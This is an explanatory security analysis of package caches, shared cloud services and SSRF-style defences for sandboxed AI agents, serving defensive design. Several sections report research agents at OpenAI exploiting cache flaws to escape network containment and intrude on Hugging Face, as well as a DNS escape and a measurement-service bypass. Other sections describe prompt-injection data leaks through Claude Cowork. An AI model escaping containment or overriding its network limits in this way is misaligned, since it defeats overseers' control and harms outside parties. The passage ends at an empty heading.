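Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Agents that write code need packages for the same reason. If an agent's machine has no internet access, its operator can put a package cache on the internal network. Installation then works as follows:

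1. The agent runs an installer, which the operator has set to contact the cache instead of the public registry.
2. The installer asks the cache for a package by name, often with a version number and a login.
3. If the cache already holds a copy, it returns that copy, and nothing leaves the internal network.
4. Otherwise, the cache connects to the public registry, downloads the package, stores a copy and returns it.
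5. The installer repeats the process for any other packages that the first one needs.

The agent's machine has connected only to an internal address, so it has broken no firewall rule. The cache needs wider network access than its clients because it fetches what they can't reach. Under the same restrictions, it could return only what it had already stored. The operator therefore relies on the cache's software, as well as the firewall, to control which outside requests a restricted machine can cause.

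A cache is poorly suited to that role because it is often a large application with user accounts, storage, administration pages and support for many package formats. A flaw in any of these might let a client direct the cache's requests somewhere else.

Even so, a cache is usually safer than direct access to public registries, because it gives the operator one place to record downloads and block malicious packages. But it is a mistake to treat the machines behind it as having no internet access.

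### ChatGPT's container

ChatGPT has used this design in the OpenAI-hosted container where it can run code. Willison (2026) found in January that code in the container couldn't make outbound requests but could still install Python and JavaScript packages (*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*).

Willison asked ChatGPT to examine the container and explain how this worked. It reported that the installers used an internal OpenAI server, with an account named "reader". The settings listed addresses on that server for seven kinds of package source, including some for languages the container couldn't yet run. The name of one network setting ended in "packages_only".

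That name describes what the designers wanted. A firewall can limit the container to contacting the internal server, but the server itself has to ensure that it passes on only packages.

The container also had a tool that downloaded files from the web. Willison's companion note, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment* (2026), describes this tool as more powerful than the networking available to ordinary code. The offline container thus had at least two intermediaries with wider network access than its own. Willison reported no way to misuse the package server, so this shows how common products work but isn't evidence of a leak.

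According to news.baeke.info (2026), a site that summarises technology writing, Willison had found by late August that the ordinary ChatGPT container no longer installed packages. A newer OpenAI product called Work ran code with real internet access. Both arrangements are easier to understand than a container that is offline except for its cache, although an agent in Work can send data to many more places.

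### The assumption that failed at OpenAI

OpenAI's research environment, where the company trained and tested models, had a similar design but carried more risk. Some tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI turned off certain safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that each run had its own container, with network limits that depended on the task. The containers got packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package cache that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Some runs could also reach web content through a separate service, WebCache. OpenAI chose the package cache to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable.

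Between May and July 2026, agents used weaknesses in the package cache, including SSRF, to reach the internet. An intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, followed in July.

The design assumed that blocking a run's direct internet access would block all of its internet access. OpenAI's outbound controls refused a direct attempt to connect, so the rule on the containers worked as written. The company acknowledges that this rule was insufficient because the containers could reach shared services that had their own outside connections.

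The cache also weakened the separation between runs. Many runs shared a login, so the cache couldn't reliably distinguish them or give a risky run fewer permissions. Runs could also write to the cache, which gave supposedly separate containers a common place to store data.

This was transitive access that also involved an SSRF flaw. JFrog could fix flaws in its software, but only OpenAI could stop treating a service with internet access as a safe internal destination.

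### From repairing the cache to removing it

OpenAI first tried to make the cache safer. On 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion, it removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable and limited the types of request agents could make. It also reported a flaw to JFrog. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents again reached the internet through the cache, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

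The early repairs were sensible, but the cache still had internet access and accepted requests from agents, so any other serious flaw could reopen the route. This is strong evidence against relying on patches alone when the clients can find new flaws.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the research containers from using the cache, and it later removed the cache from that environment completely. Its longer-term plan includes these changes:

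- High-risk or untrusted workloads may have neither direct nor transitive internet access, and technical controls enforce the ban.
- These workloads may use a cached web service for specific needs. Other research workloads may also use the service, including to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.
- One layer of network isolation works at the sandbox, and an independent layer works across the wider cluster of machines.
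- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that the workloads can still reach.
- Workloads and compromised services can't change their own network limits.
- OpenAI uses its own models to test the boundary regularly.

The ban on transitive access is the most important change because it covers the route by which the restriction failed. A firewall rule for the workload restricts only its direct connections. To apply the ban, an operator has to list every service the workload can contact, then every destination those services can contact, and so on.

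A second layer of isolation doesn't help if it repeats the first layer's mistake. If an operator lists a package cache as a safe destination in both layers, both will allow the connection, so at least one layer must also limit what the cache can reach.

The cached web service raises the same concern as the package cache if it fetches missing pages from the live web. If it returns only pages stored in advance, a request for a missing page fails. The earlier WebCache could even pass on requests that changed data on outside sites, so a product called a "cache" may do more than return stored copies.

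According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese account, OpenAI saved and indexed real web pages so that its models could practise searching and browsing offline. All reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its most advanced models now uses these stored pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a comparable setting for some business customers. The drawback is that pages may be out of date or missing.

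OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the incident, the company paused research runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one. On 18 August, many runs involving Astra, a model then in development, were still waiting to move to the new environment.

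Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI didn't give a separate figure for removing the package cache.

### Other services at the boundary

Removing the cache closed one route, but the environment still contained other intermediaries. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS server. Like a package cache, a DNS server makes requests on behalf of other machines, so it also needs limits on what it passes on.

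OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company then used its strongest models to test the new boundary. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models found flaws, including ways out of the small virtual machines used as sandboxes. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects and to the Linux kernel.

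The tests also revealed a fault similar to the one in the package cache. To run and monitor its experiments, OpenAI has to keep some outside connections open for performance measurements, logs and identity checks. 虎嗅网 reports that an agent got a measurement service to contact an outside address on its behalf.

OpenAI says it has fixed the problem. The result is good evidence that a ban on transitive access has to cover every supporting service, including those that people don't usually think of as fetching data.

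According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company currently relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research. 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model, a virtual machine that separates the work from the host computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the run. A central control can block a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and output from research runs of the most advanced models also stops if that control fails. This is much better than the response in September, but an agent could still send data before monitoring detects the connection.

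OpenAI acknowledges that even several layers of defense can't guarantee containment of more capable models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). It therefore keeps testing the boundary after each repair.

### A new threat or a familiar failure?

In its technical report, OpenAI presents the incident partly as a new kind of threat, calling it "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". OpenAI argues that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs a person to direct it throughout.

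The best evidence for this reading is that the agents found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, then found another way out within days of the first repairs. The October tests also support it, because the agents found flaws in isolation software that many other organisations use. But those tests took hundreds of billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, so they don't show that an agent could find such flaws using few tokens on an ordinary task.

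Security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the problem is a familiar one. He says OpenAI put a shared service with internet access inside the boundary and let every agent reach it. He compares this with web browsers, whose designers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox and so add more barriers around it.

OpenAI's own account contains much evidence for Horatau's view. The shared login and write access were ordinary design weaknesses. In late May, an internal team noticed internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The September case also began with a configuration error.

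In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for ordinary products, but researchers sometimes need to test a model without those safeguards, and the network boundary has to hold during those tests.

The two readings are compatible. Horatau himself describes most of the reported capabilities as "a joint property of the model and an environment". OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, likewise discusses both AI's new abilities and security problems that "have persisted for decades".

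The familiar design failure better explains why flaws in one program opened a route to the internet, while the agents' abilities better explain why patching the known flaws protected the cache only briefly. The design failure is the more useful place for an operator to start, because removing a shared route works however capable the agents are. Their abilities matter when deciding whether a well-maintained cache is safe enough to keep.

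### Alternatives to a shared cache

An operator can replace the cache or reduce the harm it can do. The main options differ in whether they remove its internet access.

| Option | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt image | The need for a package service during the run | Any harmful code already in the image | Rebuilding the image for new or updated packages |
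| Read-only mirror with no outgoing connections | Downloads from the internet at a client's request | Flaws in the mirror that affect its clients | Choosing, storing and updating packages in advance |
| Per-workload credentials | The shared identity of different runs | The cache's internet access | Issuing, limiting and cancelling many logins |
| Egress allowlist for the cache | Connections to unapproved outside hosts | Access to the approved registries | Keeping the list accurate |

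A prebuilt image is a copy of a container's files with the necessary packages already installed. A separate machine builds it before the agent starts, so the agent's machine doesn't need to connect to a package service. This is the strongest option for a test with a known set of tasks. It works less well for a general coding agent, which may need another package partway through a job and then have to work without it or wait for a new image.

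A read-only mirror is more flexible because the agent can choose from a stored collection of packages. But a server called "read-only" because it refuses uploads may still download a missing package when a client requests it, which leaves the route to the internet open. A safer design uses a separate process to download and check packages, then copy them to a mirror that has no outgoing connections.

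Even if an agent finds a flaw in the mirror's software, a network rule outside the mirror can still block access to the internet. But the agent might be able to alter packages that other runs install, so the mirror's storage should also be read-only. The operator has to store many packages that may never be used, and new releases arrive late. A short delay can be useful, though, because it gives others time to discover a malicious release.

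Per-workload credentials give each run its own login, preferably one that expires when the run ends and allows only downloads. Staff can then trace a suspicious request to one run and cancel its access without interrupting the others. However, separate logins don't change what the cache can reach. OpenAI had already removed the shared login from new runs when agents got out through the cache on 8 July, so network limits are still needed alongside better credentials.

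An egress allowlist for the cache is often the easiest improvement to an existing system. The operator permits the cache to contact only the registries it needs and enforces the rule outside the cache, where a flaw in the cache can't turn it off. Some registries keep package files on other hosts, so the operator has to maintain the list. The cache can still connect to other internal services unless a separate rule blocks those connections.

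A prebuilt image or a mirror with no outgoing connections is worth the inconvenience for agents that test security flaws or run untrusted code. A cache with separate logins and a short egress allowlist may be a reasonable compromise for an ordinary coding agent with no access to secrets.

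## When does a permitted cloud service lead to a destination that is not permitted?

A permitted cloud service can lead to an unpermitted destination in two ways. If many customers share the service, an allowlist entry for its host name may also permit strangers' accounts. And if the service fetches web addresses for its users, the agent's allowlist doesn't restrict those requests.

An operator may be able to do without a package cache, but many agents need a cloud service to store their files, host their code or run their model. Cloud providers have therefore built controls that check who owns the account a request goes to, as well as which service. These controls address the cause of the problem, but many services lack them.

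### A host name does not identify an owner

A host name identifies the service that should receive a request, but the customer's account often appears in the path or the credentials. Encryption hides the path and credentials from an ordinary firewall, so a rule that permits the host name also permits requests to every account that shares it.

Blocking a shared domain name is rarely practical. Microsoft gives the example of Outlook on the web, which many organisations reach through the same name. A company that blocked that name to keep employees out of other organisations' accounts would also lose access to its own mail.

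Some storage services give each account its own host name, so an operator can list only the intended ones. But a wildcard entry for the whole service permits all of them.

Code hosting raises a similar problem. Anthropic includes GitHub's domains in the network requirements for Claude Science, a product in which Claude installs packages and runs code. Some packages come from GitHub, but the code Claude runs can also upload changes through those domains. If an operator sets up an internal mirror for Python packages, the product removes the public Python registry from its allowlist but keeps GitHub.

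The usual SSRF defences wouldn't stop an agent from sending data to a stranger's account on a permitted cloud service. The company's account and the stranger's are on the same service, so checks on the host name, the redirects and the IP address would all pass. This is not SSRF in the strict sense, because the agent contacts the intended host directly and no server has to make a misdirected request for it, though one could argue that the account is the real destination.

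### Services that make their own requests

Some cloud services download content from web addresses that their customers supply, as vLLM does with images and audio. An agent that is permitted to use such a service can reach other sites through it, including sites that are not permitted. This is transitive access, and it resembles origin laundering because the agent reaches those sites through one approved name.

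The operator therefore needs a second list that limits the service's own requests. Microsoft offers one for Azure OpenAI and several of its other AI services, including those that process images, documents and speech. To use it, the customer turns on a setting that restricts outgoing connections and lists up to 1,000 permitted host names. Changes can take 15 minutes to take effect, so the operator can't rely on removing a host from the list to block it immediately.

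This list has the same weakness as the agent's allowlist if it includes a host that many customers share. It also applies only to the operator's own account with the AI service, so if the agent can use the service through another customer's account, that customer's settings apply instead. The operator therefore needs to restrict both the account the agent uses and the hosts that account may contact.

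### How Anthropic responded to reports of leaks

Researchers have reported data leaving agent products through cloud services that the products were allowed to contact. Willison (2026) noted one report in January about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work.

According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first classed an earlier report about Claude as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. The company advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. It later accepted that such reports fell within the scope of its security programme.

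The company's own data cast doubt on that first advice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as the number grew. In the Cowork case, safeguards in the model had nothing unusual to detect.

Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function the agent can reach through it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) draws the same lesson from the case.

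The fix covers both kinds of mismatch. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and Anthropic placed a proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, which ties them to the right account. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's service fetch content from elsewhere.

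The proxy runs in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic therefore has to protect the proxy from the nearby code it restricts. The engineers also report that the standard isolation software held up while their own allowlist proxy failed. The new proxy is also custom software, so it needs the same scrutiny.

Anthropic could make this repair because it issues the tokens and runs the service. An operator whose agent uses another company's service may have no simple way to recognise the right token, and depends more on the controls that company provides.

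### What each rule permits in a storage example

Suppose an agent runs on a company's private network at AWS and saves reports to Amazon S3, a storage service. The company owns one storage area, called a bucket, and a developer has another in a personal account. AWS warns that the developer could set up the personal bucket to accept uploads made with company credentials, so company data could end up there by accident or on purpose.

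The table compares three network rules. "Identity" means the user or role whose credentials accompany the request. Each bucket's own permissions also apply, so a request that the network allows may still fail.

| Request | Rule that permits S3 by name | Rule that identity and bucket have the same owner | Rule that the company owns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company identity to company bucket | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
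| Company identity to developer's personal bucket | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Another organisation's identity to its own bucket | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Another organisation's identity to company bucket | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The rule on names treats these requests the same way. The rule in the middle column requires the identity and the bucket to have the same owner, but doesn't specify which organisation that must be. According to AWS's *Perimeter overview*, it therefore fails to stop an outsider's identity from reaching that outsider's own storage. A sound rule specifies the company's organisation ID and requires both the identity and the bucket to match it.

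### Rules that the cloud provider enforces

AWS customers can apply ownership rules in two places. One is an organisation-wide policy, which limits what the company's own identities can reach, wherever they connect from. It does not restrict outsiders' identities, even when they are used on the company's network.

The second place is a private endpoint, which connects the customer's network to a cloud service. A policy on the endpoint covers every identity that connects through it, including an outsider's, but not traffic that reaches the service by another route. An operator whose agent runs code therefore needs both the endpoint policy and a network rule that blocks the other routes. The organisation-wide policy is still useful if someone uses the agent's credentials elsewhere.

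These policies are part of what AWS calls a data perimeter. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines this as rules that let only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. The cloud provider can check all three conditions without a separate proxy to decrypt the traffic, because its own service receives the request and can identify the accounts involved.

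A strict ownership rule needs exceptions. It would block the ready-made models that one of AWS's machine-learning services keeps in buckets owned by AWS. A company may also need to exchange files with a partner. AWS recommends that a rule for a partner's bucket include both the bucket's name and the partner's account number. If the partner deleted the bucket, a stranger could create a new one with the same name, and a rule that included only the name would allow access to the stranger's bucket.

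Google's version is called a service perimeter. The customer draws a boundary around their cloud resources, and Google blocks traffic between its services across that boundary unless a rule permits it. Copying a file between two storage areas works if both are inside the perimeter and fails if one is outside. Google Cloud also offers a trial mode that only records the requests a perimeter would block.

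Microsoft's *Virtual network service endpoint policies for Azure Storage* explains that a common Azure network rule, which permits storage traffic to a whole region, allows traffic to any customer's account there. An endpoint policy lists the permitted accounts and blocks traffic to all others. The operator has to attach a policy to each part of the network that needs one, because without a policy every storage account is reachable.

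### Tenant restrictions and encrypted traffic

Office software needs a different control because employees sign in to it through a shared Microsoft service. Microsoft calls each organisation's separate set of accounts and settings a tenant. Its tenant restrictions let a company choose which tenants people can sign in to from its network. The original version works as follows:

1. A program sends an encrypted sign-in request, which the company's proxy intercepts and decrypts.
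2. The proxy adds a header that lists the permitted tenants. It replaces any such header already in the request, so the program can't supply its own list.
3. The proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it to Microsoft.
4. Microsoft issues a token, which the program needs to open the service, only if the tenant is on the list.

To decrypt traffic this way, the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the real site's, so the operator has to make each program trust the authority that issued it. The operator must also prevent programs from bypassing the proxy. The proxy can read passwords and tokens, so it needs strong protection.

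Tenant restrictions require the proxy to decrypt only sign-in traffic, not every email and file, but some programs still can't work through the proxy. Microsoft's apps on Android 7.0 and later reject the proxy's certificate because they ignore certificates that users install. Some device-registration traffic also has to bypass inspection because the device proves its identity with its own certificate. An agent's container should be easier to manage than an employee's phone because the operator can install the proxy's certificate when building the container, though a program with its own fixed list of trusted authorities could still reject the certificate.

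A check at sign-in controls who can get a token on the company's network, but it doesn't cover tokens obtained elsewhere. It also doesn't cover shared files and meetings that don't require a sign-in.

A newer version of tenant restrictions can also check some requests after sign-in. But according to Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2*, companies that add the header with their own proxy get only the sign-in check. The fuller protection is available on managed Windows devices, but it doesn't cover a copied token used with another company's app. An agent in a Linux container behind a corporate proxy would therefore get only the sign-in check.

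Anthropic's repaired proxy is stricter because it checks the token on every request to the company's API. To do the same for another service, an operator would have to decrypt all its traffic and know which part of each request identifies the account. The operator would also have to update the proxy if the service changed its request format.

### Services that lack account rules

Each of these controls covers only some services, and the gaps are easy to miss because a connection usually works when no account rule applies.

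| Control | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AWS endpoint policies | AWS services that support them | Other AWS services, and non-AWS services with a private endpoint |
| Google service perimeters | Supported Google Cloud services | Unsupported Google services, and other companies' services |
| Azure service endpoint policies | Azure Storage | All other services, and traffic from a company's own buildings |
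| Tenant restrictions through a proxy | Sign-in through Microsoft | Tokens from elsewhere, and access without a sign-in |

The default policy on a private endpoint allows full access, according to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*. The endpoint also allows full access if the service doesn't support endpoint policies. Support can vary within one product. AWS says its database service Neptune Analytics supports these policies for requests to the data but not for requests that manage the service. An operator therefore has to check each interface the agent can reach.

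Google's perimeters don't block access to other companies' services on the internet, so Google Cloud's *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter for a Virtual Private Cloud* tells customers to add network rules that deny traffic to external services. Google also offers a restricted network address that can block calls to Google services the perimeters don't support. Perimeters are designed mainly to control the contents of stored files, and details such as the names of storage areas may cross the boundary unchecked. Google recommends protecting those details with ordinary access permissions.

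Azure's endpoint policies don't work with most managed services that run inside a customer's network. Some of these services need their own storage accounts and may stop working if a policy blocks those accounts. Microsoft provides no central log for the policies, which makes mistakes harder to find.

Even a complete account rule doesn't control what an agent does within a permitted account. For example, an agent could put a secret in a public code repository that the company owns, and the request would pass the ownership check. AWS describes data perimeters as coarse controls that don't replace detailed permissions. Those permissions shouldn't let the agent make private files public.

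If a shared service has no account rule, an operator should assume that permitting its name gives access to every customer's account. An agent with private data should then reach the service only through a narrow tool that uses the company's account and offers only the few actions the task needs. If the operator can't build such a tool, it is safer to leave the service off the allowlist.

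## Which defences carry over to agents, and what do they leave open?

Egress proxies and network segmentation carry over best, because they limit where connections can go and the agent can't turn them off. Checks inside a fetcher are still worth having, but they cover only the requests made through that fetcher. None of the SSRF defences reliably stops an agent from sending private data to a destination it is allowed to contact, so operators need other controls to prevent that.

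### A test for each defence

Developers designed most SSRF defences for an outsider who supplies an address to a fixed piece of code. Agents differ from that case in several ways. A defence carries over fully if it still works when:

- the requester can write and run code, so it doesn't have to use the fetcher;
- a model chooses the address, perhaps because of text on a hostile page;
- the harm lies in what the request sends, not in what comes back.

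| Defence | Assumption it rests on | Verdict | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address validation | Every request passes through the check, and the developer can list safe destinations | Carries over in part | Code that opens its own connections |
| Checks on resolved addresses | The dangerous destinations are internal | Carries over in part | Public servers that collect data |
| Safe client settings | Every request uses the same client | Carries over in part | Code that uses a different client |
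| Changes to responses | The harm comes from the reply | Does not carry over | Data that has already left |
| Egress proxy | Traffic has no other way out | Carries over | Data sent to permitted destinations |
| Network segmentation | Reachable services have no wider access | Carries over | Intermediaries that do have wider access |
| Authentication of internal services | The requester has no valid credentials | Carries over in part | Tools that attach credentials automatically |
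| Hardened metadata endpoint | A forged request can't follow the full procedure | Carries over in part | Code running on the machine |

This ranking differs from the usual one for web applications. Wessels and colleagues treat proxies and segmentation as additional measures, because they address leaks of local resources and perhaps reconnaissance but leave the other classes of attack possible. Their proxy keeps requests away from internal machines. A proxy for an agent can also block requests to unknown public servers, which helps when an attacker tries to steer the agent to an outside server.

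### Checks inside the fetcher

Address validation works when a model chooses the address, as long as ordinary code does the checking. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested a related control, limits on which tools a model may call. Even with a list of permitted tools and an explicit prohibition in the prompt, up to 37% of adversarial attempts succeeded. A proxy that enforced the same kind of rule outside the model reduced unauthorised calls to zero. The experiment didn't test web addresses, but the same reasoning applies.

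Validation can't stop requests that bypass the check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox with a list of allowed domains. Anthropic says this list covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's own page fetcher, which follows separate permission rules. It also doesn't cover local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access. An operator who sets only the sandbox's list restricts just one of several ways the agent can make requests. Anthropic's solution is to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary.

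Checks on resolved addresses, including IP pinning, protect internal services when an attacker tries to make a fetcher send requests to them. They do little to stop an attacker from making an agent send data to an outside server, because that server can have a public address.

*Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, puts these checks in a proxy outside the agent's machine. If a name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks it up, checks the address and connects to that same address. For any other name, the proxy waits for a person to approve the connection before looking it up. This is sensible because a DNS lookup can itself send a request outside the network.

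Safe client settings, such as accepting only web protocols and checking every redirect, also remain useful in a fetcher. Like address validation, they do not affect code that uses another client.

### Replies, credentials and metadata

Changes to what a server returns, such as wrapping fetched content or making every reply take the same time, can hinder laundering and reconnaissance. Wessels and colleagues note that these changes don't prevent bridging, attacks on server-side browsers or leaks of local resources.

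Defences that hide replies suit agents even less well. A fetcher has to return readable pages to be useful, and hiding a reply can't take back data that the request has already delivered.

Authentication is more useful. If an administration page requires a login, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend, a misled fetcher can reach the page but can't use it. This also works against code, as long as the agent has no valid credentials.

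*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) extends this to traffic between agents, tool servers and the gateway that connects them. It recommends mutual TLS, in which both sides of an encrypted connection prove their identity with certificates. This defence is weaker when a tool adds its own credentials to every request, because a hostile page can mislead the agent into calling that tool, and the internal service then receives a valid login. Each tool therefore needs its own credentials with narrow permissions. Authentication at internal services also doesn't stop an agent from sending data to an outside server.

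A hardened metadata endpoint such as AWS's IMDSv2 stops a simple fetcher but not code that can follow the endpoint's normal procedure for access. An operator should therefore block the endpoint for an agent that runs code.

### Making an egress proxy hard to avoid

An egress proxy enforces a boundary only if the agent can't connect without it. On Linux, Claude Code runs a sandboxed command in a separate network environment with no connection to the user's network. The command can connect out only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The operating system enforces this restriction, and Anthropic says that programs that ignore the settings pointing them to the proxy, such as most database drivers, fail to connect.

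The proxy should refuse any destination that no rule permits. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, describes a proxy that checks each request against an ordered list of rules about hosts, paths and request methods, then against ready-made rules for common package registries, and refuses everything else. The proxy gives a reason when it refuses, so a tool fails at once instead of waiting. Its audit mode records what a policy would block without blocking it, so operators can find missing rules before they turn on enforcement.

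Setting up a task often requires more access than doing it. In *Avalon-M1*, the software can switch to a stricter policy before the agent's first command, and it waits until the new policy is in force. OpenAI's Codex coding agent similarly separates setup from the task when it runs in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup scripts can use the network and any configured secrets. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the agent from the internet. Removing the secrets is especially useful because the agent then can't leak them.

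Refusal by default also has to cover failures. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If it can't start, commands run without it unless the operator has chosen otherwise. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also ask to retry it outside, and in some modes the retry needs no human approval. These defaults are reasonable for a developer who wants fewer interruptions, but an operator who relies on the sandbox as a security boundary should use the settings Anthropic provides to close these gaps.

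### A separate list for each tool

If all of an agent's tools share an allowlist, each tool can contact every destination that any of them needs. *enclawed* (2026), a design for securing AI assistants, requires each extension that uses the network to declare the hosts it will contact, and narrows the general allowlist to those hosts while the extension runs. This check runs inside the assistant's own software, so for strict use the paper also calls for network controls in the operating system's kernel.

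A shared proxy can apply the right list only if it can identify the agent making each request. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system for running coding agents in which each agent has its own proxy identity. On Linux, a sandbox must present a random token on every connection, which stops it from using another agent's permissions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a central egress service that receives the sandbox's identity with each connection and keeps separate request logs. OpenAI's package cache lacked this separation because many runs shared a login.

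### What a proxy can read

The rules a proxy can enforce depend on how much of the traffic it can read.

| Point of control | Information available | What a rule can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | IP address and port | One server address from another |
| Proxy that does not decrypt | The host name the program requests | One host from another |
| Proxy that decrypts | The method, full address, headers and body | Reading from uploading, and one account from another if the request identifies it |

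Joos and Pradel (2026) note in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending stolen data can look the same at the connection level, because each is an encrypted connection to some IP address on the same port. Their system therefore blocks outside connections except those to a proxy, which decrypts web traffic.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the host name the program gives it. Docker and Anthropic both warn about domain fronting, in which that host name differs from the real destination inside the encrypted request. Decrypting the traffic lets a proxy compare the two. Both companies also warn that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data out.

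Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that sandboxing ensures that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". The company's product documentation more cautiously says that the sandbox reduces risk but is "not a complete isolation boundary". The documentation's description is the correct one for any agent that can contact a shared site.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can limit requests by method and path, but programs have to trust its certificate, and some programming languages keep their own stores of trusted certificates.

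A proxy that decrypts traffic can also keep credentials away from the agent. An experimental setting in Claude Code gives commands a placeholder instead of the real credential, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to chosen hosts. *Aegis OS* describes a similar method. The placeholder is useless to a thief, but a misled agent can still use the real credential through the proxy for anything its permissions allow.

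### Network segmentation

Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule permits it. It protects internal services even when a program uses neither the fetcher nor a proxy.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies this to Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Its policy blocks traffic in both directions by default and lets an agent contact only the cluster's DNS service, the tool gateway and a few named outside hosts, usually just the one that provides the model. The agent has no route to the interface that controls the cluster. Sandboxes for running code usually get no outside access.

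The outside rules have to use host names because a service's IP addresses can change. Ordinary Kubernetes network policies work with IP addresses, so the paper recommends additional software that supports host names.

Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2026), in *SNAS*, describe a system that the data company Snowflake has run for two years. It controls outside connections from customers' code, which the company treats as untrusted. It works as follows:

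1. A customer lists the outside services a job may contact.
2. A central service looks up their addresses, writes a policy for that job and signs it.
3. The machine running the job checks every outgoing packet against the policy.
4. A proxy on another machine verifies the signature and checks the traffic again.

An attacker who takes over the machine running the job can't add a destination, because that machine doesn't have the signing key. If a proxy fails, its connections break rather than continuing unchecked. The check on the job's machine added less than 50 microseconds in 99% of cases, so delay is a poor reason to avoid this kind of control.

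This is good evidence that an operator can restrict untrusted code at large scale, but the measurements cover speed and reliability, not how many attacks were stopped. The rules also use IP addresses and ports, so they can't distinguish two accounts on the same shared service.

As OpenAI's package cache showed, each intermediary in a zone needs its own outgoing rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and their tools, recommends blocking unneeded internal routes and recording all traffic between zones. Those records can help an operator find intermediaries missing from the original plan.

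### Tracking what shaped a request

SSRF defences examine a request's destination, but an agent's operator also needs to know why the agent made the request. Provenance tracking records which inputs contributed to an action. Lan and colleagues suggest adapting taint tracking, a method that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program:

1. The software marks text from a web page as untrusted when it arrives.
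2. Anything derived from that text receives the same mark.
3. If marked data reaches a sensitive operation, such as a network request, the software blocks the operation, asks the user or records it.

Marking each request by where it came from could catch a secret that leaves in small pieces, because the mark doesn't depend on what the request looks like. Lan and colleagues propose this method but don't test it.

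The mark is hard to follow through a model, because any text the model has read might affect anything it writes. If every later request were marked as untrusted, much legitimate browsing would be blocked, since people often want an agent to act on what it has read, but marking only the requests that seem related to the untrusted text would miss some attacks.

The address rules that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use avoid this problem by checking only where the exact address came from. They don't detect whether a hostile page influenced the agent's choice.

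Another approach compares an agent's behaviour with its past runs. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which looks for unusual sequences of actions, applies fixed rules to sensitive values and sends unclear cases to a model. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. It is useful as an additional layer, but it would still interfere with about one legitimate run in twenty.

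### Limits on methods, volume and sequences

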